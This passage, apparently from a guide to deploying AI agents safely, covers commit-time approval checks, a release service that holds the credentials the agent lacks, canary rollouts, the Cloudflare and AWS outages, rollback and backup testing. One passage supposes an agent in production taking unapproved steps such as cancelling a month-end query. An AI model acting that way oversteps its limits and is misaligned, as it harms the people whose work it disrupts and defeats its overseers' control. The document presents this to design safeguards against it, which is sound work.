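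Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, proposes comparing only the facts on which a proposal depends. An unrelated change then leaves the approval valid, while a relevant one makes the agent start again from the current state. These facts can include company policy and the versions of the models and tools that produced the proposal. Choosing the right facts is hard. If the shop compared the whole database, every new order would invalidate the approval, but if it compared only the connection limit, it would miss changes to the memory that each connection may use.

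A lock avoids the problem by preventing other changes, but locking the database settings from Monday afternoon would also block an urgent repair that night. The shop should therefore hold the lock only while the release service checks and applies the change. It can compare versions to detect any changes made during the long wait before that.

The comparison has to happen at the moment of writing. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in October 2025 that began with a check made too early. Several copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, and no AI agent was involved. Events ran as follows:

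1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then got delayed.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The first copy resumed and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked only once, at the start.
4. The second copy deleted the old plan as part of its clean-up, which removed every address for the service in that region.

Customers in the region had trouble reaching DynamoDB for almost three hours, and the effects on other Amazon services lasted much longer. *AstronOS* (2026), a design for running long agent tasks, closes the gap between checking a change and committing it. Each commit names the version that the system checked and succeeds only if that version is still current.

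### The procedure, and a change made overnight

The release service can combine these checks in a few lines:

```
apply(approval):
    change = fetch(approval.package)      # one copy, used throughout
    if fingerprint(change) != approval.fingerprint:
        stop("draft revised")
    if now() > approval.expiry:
        stop("approval expired")

    lock(database_settings)
    if read_live(approval.relied_on) != approval.starting_values:
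        stop("starting state changed")
    if not mark_used(approval):
        stop("approval already used")
    run(change)
    result = read_live(change.expected_result)
    unlock(database_settings)
    log(approval, result)
```

"Stop" also releases the lock and records the reason. The service marks the approval as used before it runs the change, so if the service crashes halfway, a person has to look at the database before the change can be run again. The lock blocks only programs that check for it, so an administrator with the master password could still interfere.

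Suppose that at 9 p.m. on Monday a colleague speeds up the monthly sales report by raising the memory each connection may use for sorting from 16 to 64 megabytes. As with the two colliding drafts earlier, each change is safe alone, but together they could need more memory than the server has. At 4 a.m. the release service finds:

| Check | At approval | At 4 a.m. | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the package | 7c1e | 7c1e | Continue |
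| Expiry | 6 a.m. | Not yet reached | Continue |
| Connection limit | 100 | 100 | Continue |
| Sorting memory per connection | 16 MB | 64 MB | Stop |

The service does not change the database and sends the request back. In the sandbox, the agent reads the new setting and proposes giving 64 megabytes only to the login that runs the sales report and 16 to every other login. The agent tests this version, the colleague agrees, and the administrator approves a new package with a new fingerprint.

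If monitoring had been down at 4 a.m., the service couldn't have read the memory setting. The system in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) holds a change when facts are missing and may continue with it once they arrive. It rejects a change when reliable facts show a violation. A mismatch with the starting state calls for a rebase, which means rebuilding the change on the current state. Because a rebased change is a new change, *AstronOS* repeats every check on it.

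### Why the agent should not repeat its steps in production

A company could instead tell the agent to repeat in production what it did in staging. But a language model may produce different commands the second time, particularly if given different data. Suppose building the index has to wait for a long query on the live database. A fixed script would stop when it reached its time limit, but an agent might take a step nobody has approved, such as canceling the query, which could be the accountants' month-end report, or switching to a faster method that blocks new orders.

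A separate program runs only the approved package, using credentials that the agent doesn't have. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends this division for repeated operations. The agent selects a tested routine and supplies values within set limits, and ordinary code finds the target, checks the request again and carries it out. This makes the rules testable, but the agent may still pick the wrong routine, or the operation may fail.

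*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) adds that a plan shouldn't change once execution starts, because if it does, nobody can tell whether the original plan or a later change caused a failure. The researchers base this on their own reading of problem reports from 70 software projects, and they describe that reading as subjective. But the argument doesn't depend much on this evidence, because an approval means little if the approved plan can change during execution.

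An agent that can adapt is faster than a script that stops at every surprise. But for a routine change, the agent can adapt in the sandbox and submit the result for approval.

The separate program must also be the only way to change production. In a small test with synthetic tasks, Salas routed every action through one service, and 18 commands produced exactly 18 outside effects. When some workers had their own credentials, eight more effects occurred. Comparing records revealed all eight, but only after they had happened.

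#### Changes that do more than the script says

Even a fixed script can have results that nobody approved. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a script marks an invoice as paid, and a trigger in the database also adds a notification. EffectMatch runs the script inside an open transaction, lists every resulting change and compares the list with the approved one. It commits the transaction only if the lists match, and otherwise rolls it back.

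The researchers tried this on three database tasks with planted faults: an extra entry, a missing row or a wrong value. Ordinary transactions and a safeguard that inspected only the script's text both saved the wrong result in all 27 runs with a fault. EffectMatch saved none of the wrong results, and it completed all nine runs that had no planted fault. Its check for unexpected routes out of the database raised the time for a small change from 13 to 29 milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent's work.

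This protection requires somebody to write down the exact result in advance, as the researchers did for these tasks. EffectMatch also locks the tables while it compares results, so a large update could delay orders. It would suit an agent correcting 40 customer records, but not one changing the shop's connection limit, because PostgreSQL can't change that setting inside a transaction. With many outside services, EffectMatch can only check the result afterwards and stop later steps from relying on it.

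### Canary releases

Some faults appear only with real customers because a sandbox is an imperfect copy of production. A canary release exposes a small share of customers to the change first. The team decides beforehand how large that share is, what to measure, how long each stage lasts and which results will stop the release. If it decides what counts as a bad result only after seeing the results, it will be tempted to excuse them.

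The shop has only one orders database, so it can't give the new limit to just a tenth of its customers. But it can control how quickly its ten web servers start using the extra connections. Each server can currently open 10 connections, and the shop wants to raise that to 30.

| Stage | Servers allowed 30 connections | Most connections at once | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 | One day |
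| 2 | 3 | 160 | One day |
| 3 | 6 | 220 | One day |
| 4 | 10 | 300 | Through Saturday, the busiest day |

The release service returns all servers to 10 connections if free memory falls below 1 gigabyte, if the changed servers have more time-outs than the others, or if a new kind of error appears. Comparing servers on the same day is better than comparing today with yesterday, because a sale or a slow payment provider affects all the servers. This comparison can't reveal a problem in the database they share, so the shop also monitors free memory. The shop can't introduce the index gradually, because it affects every query as soon as it exists.

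Large companies use similar steps. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on releasing software, describes two examples. Vercel, which hosts websites, releases a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to release a change everywhere.

#### How many requests are enough

If a fault strikes a share p of requests at random, the chance that it appears at least once in n requests is

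$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a fault that strikes one request in 10,000:

| Requests in the canary | Chance that the fault appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% |
| 46,000 | 99.0% |

As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 3/p requests for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a fraction p of requests. For a fault that affects 1 request in 10,000, that is about 30,000 requests. If an online shop handles 300,000 requests a day, spread evenly over ten servers, a change on one server reaches that number in a day. A canary release with 1% of the traffic would take ten days.

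A fault that appears may still go unnoticed. Suppose one request in 1,000 already fails for ordinary reasons, such as a customer's bad connection. In 30,000 requests, the canary has about 30 failures without the fault and 33 with it, but chance alone often moves the count by five or six. The canary would need about 900,000 requests, or 30 days on one server, for the extra failures to reach three times the usual variation and stand out clearly. Watching for new kinds of error is much more sensitive than watching the total, because if the fault produces an error message that nobody has seen before, one occurrence can be enough to reveal it.

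The formula also holds only if faults occur at random. A fault that occurs only when the monthly report runs won't appear on other days, no matter how many requests the system handles.

A canary is most useful against severe faults. If a change made every request on the affected servers fail and the team needed five minutes to stop it, about 100 requests would fail if the change had been applied to one server, and about 1,000 if it had been applied to all ten.

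### Two Cloudflare outages

A canary works only if people or programs can notice a fault before the change has spread everywhere. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025 because changes spread too quickly for faults to be noticed first. In both cases, ordinary changes to the company's own systems, rather than agent errors, triggered faults in existing software.

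*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first outage to a change in database permissions. The change caused a query that builds a bot-detection file to return duplicate rows, which doubled the file's size. The network's software normally used about 60 entries and had room for 200, and it failed when the file exceeded that limit.

Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. This did not limit the effect, because every five minutes the query produced a new file that went to the entire network at once. The file was bad if the query had run on a part that already had the change, and good otherwise. The network therefore failed and recovered repeatedly, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

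In the second outage, on December 5, engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. They released that change gradually, but when an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, they turned the tool off through a separate system that sends settings to all servers within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that turning it off triggered a bug that had gone undetected for years and broke sites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for turning off a rule, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before.

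| Time (UTC) | November 18 | December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First errors | 11:28 | 08:47 |
| Change everywhere | Varied with each new file | 08:48 |
| First automatic detection | 11:31 | 08:50 |
| Main repair | 14:30 | 09:12 |
| All services normal | 17:06 | 09:12 |

In December, automatic alerts came only three minutes after the change, but the change had reached every server within one minute. Earlier tests of the software didn't help either, because they hadn't included a file that large or switched off a rule of that type.

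According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company already released new software in stages, first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. Each team defined its measures of success and failure in advance, and a failed step triggered an automatic rollback. Changes to settings skipped this process because customers and engineers valued being able to make them instantly. Cloudflare concluded that instant changes are useful but rarely necessary.

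In 2026, Cloudflare reported that most internal configuration changes now go out in stages with automatic rollback. Software that receives an unreadable file keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is the company's own estimate, but these safeguards make it plausible.

A company that uses agents risks releasing a one-line settings change through a faster process than new software because the change looks safer. The release service should send both through the same stages.

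### What rollback cannot restore

The shop can return to the old connection limit by restoring only the lines in the file that this change altered, which keeps the colleague's work on the sales report. A rollback is also a change to production and can go wrong, as switching off the testing tool did at Cloudflare.

Deleted data can be recovered only from a copy. Suppose an agent's script damages the orders table at 10 a.m. and the last backup is from 2 a.m. If 320 orders arrived in between, restoring the backup over the live database would erase them. It is safer to restore the backup to a separate server and copy only the damaged rows from there.

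Changes to a database's structure are harder to undo. If a change combines two address columns into one and deletes the originals, the previous version of the shop's software no longer works because it looks for the deleted columns. Recreating those columns doesn't restore their data. paddo recommends adding the new structure first and keeping the old one working until nobody is likely to need it. Deleting the old structure then becomes a separate change weeks later, with its own approval.

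A rollback can't recall leaked information. The shop can replace a leaked password, but it can't replace its customers' addresses. Salas therefore treats sending protected data outside the company as an effect that needs prior approval, even when the agent does it through a read-only tool. Once a message or payment has gone out, the shop can only take a compensating action.

#### Testing a backup

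A backup program that reports success has shown only that it wrote a file. To find out whether the backup works, the shop has to restore it, as Grigorev's nightly program now does. A useful test has five steps:

1. Restore the backup to an empty server that has no connection to customers, e-mail or payments.
2. Measure how long this takes. If it takes three hours, a real recovery will take at least that long.
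3. Find the newest order in the copy. Its age shows how much the shop would lose.
4. Compare the number of rows in each table with figures recorded when the backup was made.
5. Start the shop's software on the copy and look up some old and new orders.

The release service should refuse a risky change if the latest successful test is too old. Neither the agent nor the release service should have permission to delete backups.

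### Verification and the log

After the restart, the release service reads the limit back from the live database and checks that PostgreSQL lists the index as valid. Monitoring then counts time-outs through the busy hours. For the shop's change, the log might begin like this:

```
Mon 15:02  APPROVED  package 7c1e, by the administrator, until Tue 06:00
Tue 04:00  REFUSED   package 7c1e: sorting memory 64 MB, approved at 16 MB
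Tue 11:40  APPROVED  package b904, by the administrator, until Wed 06:00
Wed 04:00  STARTED   package b904, approval marked as used
Wed 04:06  APPLIED   package b904: limit 300, index valid
Wed 04:07  STAGE 1   web server 1 may open 30 connections
```

The log should back each line with the full package, the starting values, the output of every command and the version of the agent that drafted the change. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* also recommends recording the source, time and coverage of each reading. A reading of "no errors" means little if the monitoring covered only two of the ten servers. The log should leave out passwords and customers' details, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

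If the log contains "started" but not "applied", the outcome is unknown, because the release service may have crashed before, during or after the change. Zhang and colleagues stopped their system 90 times just after saving a result but before recording the outcome. The saved result was correct every time, but EffectMatch blocked all dependent work until somebody could reconcile the records. In the shop, the notice to the support team would also wait until the administrator had looked at the database.
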